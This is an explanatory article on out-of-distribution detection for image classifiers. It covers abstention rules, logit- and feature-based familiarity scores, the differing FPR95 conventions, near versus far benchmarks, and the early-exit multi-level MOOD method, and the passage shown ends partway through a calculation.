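# How out-of-distribution detectors let a classifier abstain: Outlier Exposure, MOOD and self-supervised training

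## What it means for a classifier to abstain on an unfamiliar input

An image classifier assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list. It learns from labelled examples of those classes, then returns one of them for every picture it receives, including pictures that belong to none of them. Out-of-distribution detection aims to catch such pictures. A detector scores how familiar each input is to the classifier. When the score is too low, the classifier abstains, which means it returns no class and passes the input to a person or a fallback procedure. Inputs from the same source as the training data are in-distribution, and inputs from another source are out-of-distribution (OOD). In most of this research, OOD inputs also show something that is not on the list of classes.

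*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "closed-set assumption" for the assumption that inputs in use come from the same distribution as the training data. Unfamiliar inputs violate this assumption. The survey also notes that the fields in its title overlap so heavily that researchers often use their names interchangeably.

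Take a network that has learned CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes: airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. Give it a photograph of a house number. Its last layer produces ten raw numbers $z_1, \dots, z_{10}$, the logits, one for each class, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{10} e^{z_j}}$$

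The denominator is the sum of the ten possible numerators, so the ten probabilities add up to one whatever the picture shows. There is no eleventh outcome for "none of these". The closest substitute is an even split, with a tenth for each class, which requires ten almost equal logits. If straight edges in the house number raise the truck logit to 3 while the other nine stay at 0, truck gets a probability of 69%. With a truck logit of 5, it gets 94%. Subtracting the same amount from all ten logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it divides the numerator and denominator by the same factor. Faint evidence for every class therefore gives the same probabilities as strong evidence for every class, as long as the gaps between the logits match.

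*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) measured how overconfident classifiers can be on unfamiliar inputs. A classifier of handwritten digits, given random noise, assigned its predicted class a probability of 91% on average. A CIFAR-10 network assigned its predicted class 72% on average when the pictures showed outdoor and indoor scenes. These probabilities are useless as statements of confidence, but they are still a little lower than those for familiar pictures. Hendrycks and Gimpel built their detector on that difference, using the largest softmax probability as the familiarity score. A random CIFAR-10 test picture scored higher than a random scene 95% of the time. This maximum-softmax baseline needs no extra training, and researchers still compare later methods against it.

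Whatever the score $S(x)$ is, the abstention rule has the same form. With a threshold $\gamma$,

- if $S(x) \ge \gamma$, classify;
- if $S(x) < \gamma$, abstain.

*MOOD* (Lin, Dutta Roy and Li, 2021) gives familiar inputs high scores and sets the threshold $\gamma$ so that a large share of in-distribution inputs, typically 95%, score above it. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the paper behind a widely used benchmark, scores "OOD-ness" instead, so it rejects inputs that score above the threshold. Flipping the sign of the score converts one rule into the other, but a reader who copies a threshold from one paper into the other's code will reject the wrong inputs.

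### Ambiguous inputs and unfamiliar inputs

A classifier may abstain because an input is ambiguous or because it is unfamiliar. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) calls the first ambiguity rejection and the second novelty rejection. A blurred photograph that could show a cat or a dog is ambiguous because the two classes overlap there, even though the network has seen thousands of similar pictures. A house number is novel to the same network because nothing in its training data resembled it. More training data of the same kind often fails to resolve ambiguity, because the picture may lack the necessary information or the model may be too simple to draw the true boundary. Novelty arises because no training set covers every situation, sensors break, conditions change after the data is collected, and people construct inputs to mislead the classifier.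 *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) still divides rejections into these two types.

The older theory of abstention deals with ambiguous inputs. C. K. Chow set out the optimal rejection rule in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). As Fumera, Roli and Giacinto restate it in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000), the classifier rejects an input when the largest class probability falls below a threshold $T$, and otherwise returns the most probable class. If the probabilities are exact, the largest one is the chance that the answer is right, so for any given number of rejections, the rule rejects the inputs most likely to be misclassified. Raising $T$ removes errors but also rejects some inputs that the classifier would have classified correctly.

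The condition "if the probabilities are exact" matters because Fumera and colleagues showed that, with estimated probabilities, a single threshold can fail to reproduce the optimal reject region, while a separate threshold for each class can do at least as well at every reject rate. They tested both rules on 10,944 pixels of farmland near Feltwell in England, in five crop and soil classes, and the separate thresholds performed better with both classifiers they used. However, they tuned both rules on the test pixels, which favours the rule with five thresholds, so their proof supports the idea better than their experiment does.

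Exact probabilities would not help with the house number anyway. By Bayes' rule the probability of class $w_i$ given input $x$ is

$$P(w_i \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid w_i)\,P(w_i)}{\sum_j p(x \mid w_j)\,P(w_j)}$$

and the sum in the denominator runs over the known classes only. Imagine that the ten classes are equally common, that trucks produce a picture like this one with density $10^{-30}$, and that each of the other nine classes produces it with density $10^{-33}$. All ten numbers are absurdly small. The formula divides them by one another, and truck comes out at 99.1%. Chow's rule accepts the picture at any threshold up to that figure. The information that would have exposed it, the tiny denominator, has dropped out.

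Estimating the denominator directly and abstaining wherever it is small works less well than it sounds. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) observed that then state-of-the-art generative models trained on CIFAR-10 could assign higher likelihood to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10's own images. Practical work on novelty therefore relies mostly on indirect signs of unfamiliarity inside the network. Hendrickx and colleagues trace work on novelty back to 1985, and Dubuisson and Masson treated it in 1993 as "distance rejection".

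The maximum-softmax baseline tends to give lower scores to both ambiguous and unfamiliar inputs. When Hendrycks and Gimpel tested it on CIFAR-10, it ranked a correctly classified picture above a misclassified one 93% of the time, and a familiar picture above a picture of a scene 95% of the time. This is convenient for someone who only wants fewer wrong answers, but a person who receives a low-scoring picture cannot tell from the score whether to choose between cat and dog or look for something outside the classifier's list of classes.

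### AUROC and the two quantities called FPR95

The percentages in the last paragraph are values of AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of OOD inputs correctly flagged against the share of in-distribution inputs wrongly flagged as the threshold changes. The area under it is the probability that the detector scores a random OOD input as less familiar than a random in-distribution input. A detector no better than chance gets 50%, and a perfect one gets 100%. The AUROC is the same whichever group counts as "positive", because swapping the groups and flipping the sign of the score leaves every comparison unchanged.

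AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a working system uses only one, so papers also report a figure at a single strict threshold. This is usually FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate. Its meaning depends on which group counts as positive. Hendrycks and colleagues count OOD inputs as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of in-distribution inputs that the detector wrongly flags when the threshold catches 95% of OOD inputs. Lin and colleagues count in-distribution inputs as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector misses when the threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs.

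Ten invented scores, five from each group, are enough to show how the two quantities differ. The table gives these scores for two imaginary detectors, and a score of 9 marks the most familiar inputs.

| Score | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | in | in | in | in | OOD | OOD | OOD | in | OOD | OOD |
| Detector B | in | in | OOD | in | in | in | OOD | OOD | OOD | OOD |

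With five inputs in a group, 95% rounds up to all five. To keep every in-distribution input, detector A needs a threshold of 2, which lets through the OOD inputs at 5, 4 and 3, a miss rate of 60%. To catch every OOD input, it needs a threshold of 6, which flags only the in-distribution input at 2, a false-flag rate of 20%. Detector B has a miss rate of 20% and a false-flag rate of 60%, because catching its one OOD input at 7 requires a threshold above three in-distribution inputs. Both detectors have an AUROC of 88%, because each scores the in-distribution input higher in 22 of the 25 possible pairs.

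The miss rate when 95% of in-distribution inputs are kept depends heavily on the in-distribution inputs that look least familiar, while the false-flag rate when 95% of OOD inputs are caught depends on the OOD inputs that look most familiar. Converting one rate into the other requires the underlying scores.

Papers use the name FPR95 for two different error rates, which causes confusion. For CIFAR-10 classifiers, Hendrycks and colleagues report an FPR95 of 9.5% for their method, and Lin and colleagues report 28.05% for theirs. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is the rate of familiar inputs wrongly flagged, the second is the rate of unfamiliar inputs missed, and the test images differ. Similar figures can also mislead. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) reports that its method, ODIN, reduces the miss rate from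 34.7% to 4.3%. The 34.7% is close to the 34.9% that Hendrycks and colleagues report for the maximum-softmax baseline on CIFAR-10, but only by coincidence, since the 34.9% is a false-flag rate.

### Near and far, and the pictures that stand for them

Some strangers are easier to spot than others. Near OOD inputs resemble the training classes closely, and far OOD inputs hardly at all. A few public image sets recur in almost every experiment:

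- CIFAR-10: 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs, 32 by 32 pixels, in the ten classes above.
- CIFAR-100: the same number and size of photographs, in 100 classes that CIFAR-10 does not contain.
- SVHN: house numbers from street views, also 32 by 32 pixels, with the digits 0 to 9 as classes.
- ImageNet: in its usual form about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Smaller versions include ImageNet-200 and the low-resolution Tiny ImageNet, each with 200 classes.

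For a CIFAR-10 classifier, Zhang and colleagues put CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet in the near group, and SVHN, handwritten digits, textures and scenes in the far group. The reasoning in the benchmark's first version, *OpenOOD* (2022), was that near sets differ from the training set only in what they show, while far sets also differ obviously in style. Near images can be very close to a training class. CIFAR-100 includes pickup trucks, which many people would call trucks, but by the convention of the two sets they belong to neither CIFAR-10's truck class nor its automobile class. Other overlaps are clearer, and Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 Tiny ImageNet pictures from the CIFAR-10 test because of them.

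A picture of a known class still belongs to that class when only its style changes. Zhang and colleagues treat a blurry picture of a dog as in-distribution because a classifier should still recognise the dog. They run separate tests in which the detector must accept corrupted and restyled pictures of known classes while rejecting pictures of unknown ones.

ImageNet has so many classes that similarity of meaning doesn't cleanly separate near test sets from far ones, so Zhang and colleagues sorted them by how well existing detectors did, labelling the hard sets near and the easy ones far. This is a sensible way to get a graded test, but it means near sets are harder more or less by construction. They grouped the CIFAR sets by content, and there near inputs are not always harder. In their runs, the maximum-softmax baseline reached an AUROC of 88.03% on near and 90.73% on far inputs for CIFAR-10,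 but 80.27% on near and 77.76% on far inputs for CIFAR-100. The groups have nevertheless become standard, and *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still uses them.

### One word for several machines, and one name for two methods

The term "detector" covers designs that share little beyond the abstention rule. Some detectors are separate modules, such as a filter that rejects inputs before they reach the classifier. Hendrickx and colleagues point out that such a filter works with any classifier but typically handles only novelty, because it has no information about where the classifier is uncertain. A module can also be attached to the network, like the "confidence branch" that Hendrycks and colleagues tested, a small added output that estimates how reliable the prediction is.

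Other detectors are retrained classifiers. Outlier Exposure, by Hendrycks and colleagues, continues training a classifier with example outliers until it assigns nearly equal probabilities to all classes for them. Retraining can change a classifier's accuracy on its original task. The training methods that Zhang and colleagues ran on CIFAR-10 gave accuracies from 91.16% to 95.35%, compared with 95.06% for ordinary training.

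The detectors that need the least computation leave the network unchanged and compute a score from what it already produces, as the maximum-softmax baseline does. Outlier Exposure uses the same score on a retrained network, so knowing the score is not enough to identify the detector.

Two unrelated methods are called MOOD. Multi-level MOOD, by Lin and colleagues, attaches small classifiers at intermediate layers so that easy inputs can leave the network early. Masked-image MOOD, by Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Out-of-distribution (OOD) Detection*, pretrains a network to reconstruct hidden parts of pictures. Both papers test a CIFAR-10 classifier on house numbers, with an AUROC of 96% for multi-level MOOD and 99.8% for masked-image MOOD. The comparison is uneven because multi-level MOOD used a network of 2.8 million parameters trained only on CIFAR-10, while masked-image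 MOOD used a vision transformer first trained on ImageNet-21k, a far larger collection of photographs.

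## Turning a network's outputs and features into a score

A classifier's last layer turns a feature vector $h$, the activations from the layer before, into logits $z = W^\top h + b$, and the softmax turns the logits into probabilities. A detector that leaves the network unchanged can use the features, logits or probabilities, but each step loses information. The last layer often has far fewer outputs than inputs, so different features can give identical logits, and adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities. In the formulas below, a higher score means a more familiar input, and every miss rate is for a threshold that keeps 95% of in-distribution inputs.

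### Scores from the logits

Three scores need only the logits:

$$S_{\text{softmax}} = \max_i \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}} \qquad S_{\text{logit}} = \max_i z_i \qquad S_{\text{energy}} = \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) introduced the energy score. The paper defines energy with the opposite sign, as in physics, so familiar inputs have low energy.

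Suppose a three-class network gives one picture the logits (6, 1, 0) and another (2, −3, −4). Each logit is 4 lower for the second picture, so the largest softmax probability is about 0.991 for both. The energy scores, however, are about 6.01 and 2.01, and the maximum logits are 6 and 2. If unfamiliar pictures tend to lower all the logits together, the softmax removes the difference that a detector needs to recognise them.

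The three scores are related by $\log S_{\text{softmax}} = S_{\text{logit}} - S_{\text{energy}}$. Liu and colleagues point out that familiar inputs tend to have both a higher maximum logit and a higher energy score, so the subtraction removes much of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. In their example from a CIFAR-10 network, a CIFAR-10 picture and a picture of a house number had softmax scores of 1.0 and 0.99, but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11.

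Switching that network's score from softmax to energy cut the average miss rate across six sets of OOD images from 51.04% to 33.01%. The miss rate, which is measured at a single strict threshold, fell on every set. Average AUROC, which covers all thresholds, rose only from 90.90% to 91.88%. AUROC fell on house numbers and textures, dropping from 88.50% to 85.22% on textures.

The energy score can also miss unfamiliar inputs. When a picture's logits are (6, 5.9, 5.8), the network can barely choose between the classes, and the softmax score drops to 0.37. But the energy score rises to 7.00, above the 6.01 of the confidently classified picture, because it sums the exponentials of all three logits and here all three are large. The maximum logit is 6 for both pictures. Which score works best therefore depends on whether unfamiliar inputs lower all the logits or narrow the gaps between them.

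The maximum logit is close to the energy score, which exceeds it by at most the logarithm of the number of classes (2.3 for ten classes, 6.9 for a thousand). *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (2019) recommended the maximum logit as the baseline for large classifiers. With a thousand classes, a clear photograph of one dog breed can raise the logits of several other breeds, which lowers the largest probability without changing the largest logit.

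Later work disagrees about how much the other logits matter. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues, 2025) calls the maximum logit the simplest and most powerful method, but reduces its FPR95 on ImageNet by 6.73% by adding some of the next-largest logits. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues that a softmax score with an adjustable temperature generally separates in-distribution from out-of-distribution inputs better than the maximum logit, because the softmax denominator uses every class.

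### Why unfamiliar inputs tend to score lower

Ordinary training includes no unfamiliar inputs, so it is not obvious why they should get lower scores at all. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that a network's outputs tend to drift towards one constant as its inputs move away from the training data. The constant is close to the best prediction the network could make without looking at the input:

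$$f^*_{\text{constant}} = \arg\min_{f} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(f, y_i)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss and $y_1, \dots, y_N$ are the training labels. For an ordinary classifier, the best constant output gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training data, which is 10% for each class in CIFAR-10. As the output drifts towards this constant, its largest probability falls.

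The experiments covered eight datasets, several image networks, a text transformer and three loss functions. The test inputs included corrupted photographs, sketches of known objects and product reviews by new users. Kang and colleagues measured how unfamiliar a test set was by training a small classifier to tell it apart from the training data. The network's outputs were generally closer to the best constant when the classifier could tell the two apart more easily. One loss made the network predict a mean and a spread, and the predicted spread grew on unfamiliar inputs. This counts against the simpler explanation that all outputs shrink towards zero.

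The cause seems to lie in the later layers. Training makes each layer's weights respond mainly to a limited set of directions, and the features of familiar inputs lie mostly along those directions. The features of unfamiliar inputs lie less along them, so the signal weakens from layer to layer until the biases, which are the same for every input, dominate the output. Kang and colleagues calculated what the network would return if all the features at a late layer were zero, and the result was close to the best constant. If the last layer's ten biases are all zero, features of zero give ten logits of 0, a largest probability of 10% and an energy score of 2.3.

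They also proved, for a simplified two-class network, that the output stays large only if the features at every layer keep a component along one narrow direction. The idea that unfamiliar inputs lack that component is a hypothesis based on the measurements, and the proof does not establish it.

Outputs do not always drift toward the constant. Handwritten digits that the researchers had altered to fool the classifier produced larger features than the originals, and outputs further from the constant. When the researchers blurred the pictures given to a network that estimated age from faces, its outputs drifted as expected, but they moved away from the constant when the researchers added impulse noise, which scatters extreme pixel values. The network predicted higher ages for the noisier faces, possibly because the rough texture resembled wrinkles. An unfamiliar input can therefore score as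 very familiar if it contains a pattern that the network has learned to respond to.

These experiments also differ from tests of new-class detection, because Kang and colleagues mostly changed the style or subtype of things that still belonged to the known classes. Their distance measure is informative only when the test sets have a similar mix of labels. The low softmax scores that Hendrycks and Gimpel found for scenes and noise fit the same pattern but don't establish the mechanism.

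The drift alone doesn't make a standard classifier abstain, because the classifier's best constant output is still a prediction over the known classes. Kang and colleagues trained a different CIFAR-10 network to predict the reward for each possible action: +1 for choosing the right class, −4 for choosing a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. This network's best constant output is −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining, so abstaining has the highest predicted reward. As they added noise to the images, the network abstained more and more often, without a separate detector.

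### Distances between features

If the features of unfamiliar inputs lie in unusual directions, a detector can look for that directly. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the average feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class $c$ and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how features spread around their class centres. The score is the negative squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest centre:

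$$S_{\text{Mahalanobis}} = -\min_c \,(h - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu_c)$$

The inverse covariance in the Mahalanobis distance gives less weight to directions in which the training features vary a lot. For example, suppose a class is centred at (0, 0), with a standard deviation of 3 along the first axis and 0.5 along the second. Point A at (3, 0) is further from the centre than point B at (0, 2) in Euclidean distance, 3 compared with 2. But A is one standard deviation away and B is four, so their Mahalanobis distances are 1 and 4. A threshold between the two points' distances would therefore reject A under the Euclidean measure and B under the Mahalanobis one. If the last layer's weights also ignore the second axis, B has the same logits as the class centre, so no score computed from the logits alone can distinguish them.

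All classes share one covariance matrix because a single class may have too few examples for its own. *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection* (2019) explains that a class with fewer examples than feature dimensions gives a rank-deficient matrix, which has no inverse. ImageNet, for example, has roughly 1,200 training pictures per class, while ResNet-50, a common image network, has 2,048 features. Pooling the classes avoids this problem but assumes that every class spreads in the same way.

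The score also assumes that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution. Lee and colleagues justify this by showing that Gaussian classes with a shared covariance lead to softmax class probabilities, but a softmax classifier can also have features with many other distributions. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) ran a normality test on the features of each class, and the features failed it. With a large sample, such tests reject normality even when the departure from it is slight, so the failure alone doesn't show that the score is useless.

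The best-known results for the Mahalanobis score depend heavily on two additions. In Lee and colleagues' tests of a CIFAR-10 network on pictures of house numbers, the softmax baseline had a miss rate of 67.5% and the plain Mahalanobis score had one of 45.5%. Making a small change to each picture, chosen to raise its score, cut the latter to 7.7%, and also combining several layers cut it to 3.6%. Without these additions, the score did worse than ODIN (13.5%), an earlier method that alters the picture in a similar way and rescales the logits.

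Sun and colleagues dropped the Gaussian assumption altogether. Their method scales every feature vector to length one, $\hat{h} = h / \lVert h \rVert$, and measures how far the input is from its $k$-th nearest training feature $\hat{h}_{(k)}$:

$$S_{k\text{NN}} = -\lVert \hat{h} - \hat{h}_{(k)} \rVert$$

Scaling is critical because familiar inputs tend to have longer feature vectors. Two familiar vectors of length 10 at an angle of 60 degrees are 10 apart, while an unfamiliar vector of length 2, at the same angle to one of them, is only 9.2 away from it, so the unfamiliar input looks closer without scaling. In one ImageNet experiment, scaling lowered the miss rate by 61 points. But scaling also discards the vector's length, which is a sign of familiarity if Kang and colleagues are right about the mechanism.

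The detector can also fail when $k$ is larger than the number of training pictures in a class. Sun and colleagues used $k = 50$ for CIFAR-10, where each class has 5,000 training pictures. If a class had only 30, the fiftieth-nearest neighbour of an ordinary member would belong to another class, and the detector could reject the whole class as unfamiliar.

On the same CIFAR-10 network, the nearest-neighbour score had an average miss rate of 29.15%, compared with 37.94% for Mahalanobis. Mahalanobis did better on house numbers, missing 9.24% compared with 27.97% for nearest neighbours, but worse on scenes from the Places365 collection, missing 83.50% compared with 47.84%. The nearest-neighbour score had a larger lead on ImageNet, where Mahalanobis had an average AUROC of 55.47%, little better than chance.

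Yet Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, obtained an average of 86.62% with Mahalanobis on another ImageNet network, using only its last features. When they added features from lower layers, the average fell to 56%. This is close to Sun and colleagues' figure, so the choice of layers may explain much of the disagreement, although the networks and most of the test pictures also differed.

### ViM: features and logits together

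A distance in feature space can miss inputs that the logits would catch, and the reverse, so Wang and colleagues combined the two. ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, works in four steps:

1. Shift the origin of the feature space so that the last layer no longer needs its bias.
2. Find the main directions in which the training features extend, typically 512 or 1,000 of them.
3. Take the part of the input's feature vector that lies outside all those directions. This is the residual $r$.
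4. Multiply its length by a constant $\alpha$ and treat the result as the logit of an extra class, "unfamiliar".

The constant is the average maximum logit on training pictures divided by their average residual length, which puts the extra logit on the same scale as the others. The softmax probability of the extra class says how unfamiliar the input is. With the sign reversed, ranking inputs by it is equivalent to ranking them by

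$$S_{\text{ViM}} = \log \sum_j e^{z_j} - \alpha \lVert r \rVert$$

which is the energy score minus a penalty for the residual. Say that $\alpha$ is 3 and a picture has the logits (6, 1, 0). With a residual of length 2 the extra logit is 6, and "unfamiliar" gets a probability of 50%. With a residual of length 4 the extra logit is 12 and the probability is 99.8%, although the network's own logits are the same.

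On BiT, a convolutional ImageNet network, ViM reached an average AUROC of 90.91% over four OOD sets, compared with 78.48% for energy and 84.14% for the residual alone. Wang and colleagues tested nine scores on six networks, and ViM had the highest average AUROC on all six. Its advantage shrinks when OOD images have small residuals. iNaturalist's plant photographs had the smallest residuals of the four sets, and two other methods beat ViM on them with BiT. On DeiT, a transformer, the plain softmax score had a lower average miss rate than ViM (66.43% against 69.95%).

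### What each score needs

None of these scores requires retraining, but they differ in what a user must prepare and keep.

| Score | Kept after training | Class labels to set it up | Extra work per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | nothing | no | none |
| Maximum logit | nothing | no | none |
| Energy | nothing | no | one sum |
| Mahalanobis | class centres and one matrix | yes | a distance to every class centre |
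| Nearest neighbours | training features, or a sample of them | no | a search through them |
| ViM | main directions, the last layer's weights and one constant | no | a projection, about as costly as the last layer |

For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the Mahalanobis score requires storing about 6 million numbers. Nearest neighbours with the full set of training features requires about 2.5 billion, or 10 gigabytes at four bytes each. Sun and colleagues found that a random 1% of the features worked just as well, with an average miss rate of 54.32%, compared with 54.68% for the full set. Scoring each picture took 7.04 milliseconds with either softmax or nearest neighbours on the 1% sample, 10.31 with nearest neighbours on all the features, and 35.83 with Mahalanobis.

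The feature-based scores also require access to the network's internal features, so someone who receives only probabilities from a remote service can't compute them. They can't recover the energy score either, because it depends on any constant added to all the logits, and the softmax removes that constant.

### Whether one score wins across networks

Most comparisons of detectors use one or a few networks. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet but with different training methods, using eight OOD test sets. No detector was best in every case. The kind of OOD input explained 34% of the variation in AUROC. The pairing of network and detector explained another 21%, far more than either did alone.

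SCALE, which rescales the features before computing an energy score, had the best average rank, but that rank was only 5.15 out of 21. It did very well on the conventionally trained network but much worse on some of the others. Modern training methods such as MixUp, which blends pairs of training pictures, compress the features and narrow the range of maximum logits, so techniques tuned to the usual activation pattern stop working. Detection improved as accuracy rose to about 76%, the level of the conventional network, and then declined slightly as accuracy rose further.

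The same study measured how well the softmax score distinguishes hard familiar pictures from unfamiliar ones. Its AUROC was 90.72% when the network had classified the familiar pictures correctly, but 67.70% when it had misclassified them. With the nearest-neighbour score, AUROC fell only from 89.13% to 83.96%.

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) reports a more consistent ranking on a new and difficult set of OOD pictures. Among 21 detectors, a score from the Mahalanobis family was the best or within 2.3 points of the best on every network. Methods that reshape activations or weights, such as SCALE, were the weakest group. This ranking, from different networks and harder pictures, nearly reverses the one Krumpl and colleagues found. Even the best combination of network and detector missed 64.4% of the OOD inputs.

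*SABRE* (2026), which proposes a way to select a detector on a limited budget, notes that the field often assumes a detector's success on a benchmark is stable enough to rely on in deployment. The 2026 results make this assumption hard to defend. Krumpl and colleagues advise users of conventionally trained networks to start with the detectors that lead established benchmarks. For networks trained with heavier augmentation or regularisation, they recommend either using detectors based on distances or feature statistics, such as nearest neighbours or a corrected Mahalanobis score, or testing several detectors on the network in question.

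## Reading intermediate layers and stopping early with multi-level MOOD

Most of the scores above come from the last layers of a network, so every input has to pass through the whole network before the detector can reject it. Multi-level MOOD scores some inputs at earlier layers. A grey handwritten digit, for example, differs from colour photographs of animals even in its colours, so a detector may not need the deeper layers of an animal classifier to flag the digit as unfamiliar. If so, stopping early saves computation and may even improve detection, because the detector can score each picture at the depth that suits it.

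### How the method scores a picture

Lin and colleagues built the method on MSDNet, an image classifier that other researchers had designed for early stopping. MSDNet has five blocks of four layers each. Each block is followed by an exit, a small classifier that turns the features at that depth into logits for all the classes. The fifth exit is the network's ordinary output. Lin and colleagues trained all the exits on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 using only class labels and no OOD pictures. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rises from 65.37% at exit 1 to 75.43% at exit 5, while the computation per picture rises from about 27 million to 105 million operations.

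A new picture goes through four steps:

1. Compress it losslessly as a PNG file, and divide the file size by the largest file size in the in-distribution set. The result, $L$, is the picture's normalised complexity.
2. Choose the exit $i = \min(\lceil 5L \rceil,\, 5)$.
3. Compute the energy score at that exit, and subtract the average energy score of in-distribution pictures at the same exit.
4. Compare the result with a threshold that is the same for all exits. If it is high enough, return the class that the chosen exit predicts. Otherwise, abstain.

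For a complexity of 0.37, $5L$ is 1.85, which rounds up to exit 2. The minimum in the formula caps the exit at 5 for pictures that compress worse than any in-distribution picture. Without this cap, a complexity of 1.1 would lead to exit 6, which doesn't exist.

Compressed file size roughly measures an image's complexity because compression replaces repetition with a short description. A digit from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, takes 456 bytes on average because most of it is plain background, while a CIFAR-10 photograph takes 2,271. Compression takes less than half a millisecond per picture, compared with about 20 milliseconds for the network. Earlier networks with exits stopped when an exit's confidence in its predicted class was high enough, but Lin and colleagues wanted a rule that didn't depend on the network, since it wasn't trained on OOD inputs.

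Step 3 is necessary because the raw energy scores of different exits are not on the same scale. Each exit has its own weights and receives different features. Training also leaves the overall level of the logits free, since that level affects the energy score but not the softmax probabilities. Suppose familiar pictures average 6 at exit 2 and 12 at exit 5. A score of 8 is then high for exit 2 and low for exit 5, and the subtraction turns it into +2 and −4. In the notation of the previous section, the adjusted score at exit $i$ is

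$$S_{\text{adjusted}}(x, i) = S_{\text{energy}}(x, i) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} S_{\text{energy}}(x_n, i)$$

where $x_1, \dots, x_N$ are in-distribution pictures. In the ablation on CIFAR-100, choosing exits by file size with raw energy gave an average AUROC of 84.33%, slightly worse than always using the last exit (84.51%). The adjustment raised it to 85.07%.

The subtraction aligns the average scores across exits but not their spreads. If scores for familiar pictures have a standard deviation of 1 at exit 2 and 3 at exit 5, an adjusted score of −3 is extreme at exit 2 but fairly ordinary at exit 5. A single threshold can still keep 95% of familiar pictures overall, but it may reject far more of them at one exit than at another.

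The averages should come from pictures that the network did not train on. A network fits its training pictures closely, so they tend to get higher energy scores than new pictures of the same classes, and the excess may differ between exits. Averages over training pictures would then make new pictures of familiar classes look less familiar than they are. Lin and colleagues estimate the averages on the in-distribution test set, which avoids this problem but uses the same pictures to adjust the detector and to test it. With 10,000 test pictures and only five averages, the distortion is probably tiny, but it would still be better to set the averages and the threshold on a separate batch of familiar pictures and keep the test set for the final check.

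### The gain over the last exit

Lin and colleagues tested the method on ten OOD sets, from MNIST digits to photographs of scenes. With CIFAR-10 as the training set, the average AUROC over five runs was 91.26%, compared with 90.48% for energy at the last exit of the same network. With CIFAR-100, it was 84.97%, compared with 84.51% for energy and 84.89% for ODIN, both at the last exit. The CIFAR-100 gain over energy is less than half a point, with a reported variation of 0.26 points between runs.

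The size of the improvement in miss rate, again with 95% of familiar pictures kept, is less clear. In the main results for CIFAR-10, the miss rate is 28.05% for multi-level MOOD and 33.62% for energy at the last exit, a gain of almost six points. But the separate results for the ten sets average only 29.99% at the last exit, which would reduce the gain to about two points.

One of the ten sets, STL10, is a poor test for a CIFAR-10 classifier because nine of its ten classes are also CIFAR-10 classes. Lin, Dutta Roy and Li's code page lists only the other nine sets. Without STL10, the CIFAR-10 averages rise to 94.61% for the method and 93.84% for the last exit, and the gap between them stays the same.

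The savings in computation are larger than the gains in accuracy. Lin and colleagues report a reduction of up to 71.05% on the simplest pictures and 22.02% on average, although their operation counts (79.4 million compared with 105.1 million) imply about 24%. These figures cover OOD pictures only. Most inputs to a working classifier are familiar, and the familiar inputs here, CIFAR-10 photographs, have larger files than the average OOD picture in this test, so they would tend to go deeper into the network and save less computation.

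A fixed exit does about as well as multi-level MOOD. In the CIFAR-100 ablation, exit 4 alone reached an AUROC of 85.31%, compared with 85.07% for multi-level MOOD, with 11% more computation and almost the same classification accuracy. For CIFAR-10, exit 3 alone averaged 92.45%, compared with 91.29%. MOOD's rule for choosing an exit still has an advantage, because it needs no OOD data and a user could not have known in advance which fixed exit would be best. But the differences are small enough for the choice of compressor to matter. With JPEG2000 instead of PNG, multi-level MOOD reached 85.58% on CIFAR-100 with slightly more computation.

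A more obvious way to stop early is to check the exits in order and abstain at the first one that flags the picture as unfamiliar. Lin and colleagues tried this with a separate threshold at each exit, set to keep 95% of familiar pictures. The average miss rate on CIFAR-100 was 66.35%, worse than when they chose the exit by file size (57.09%) or even at random (60.78%).

The trouble is that a familiar picture now has to pass five tests. If the tests were independent and each flagged 5% of normal inputs, the share flagged at least once would be

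$$1 - 0.95^5 \approx 22.6\%$$

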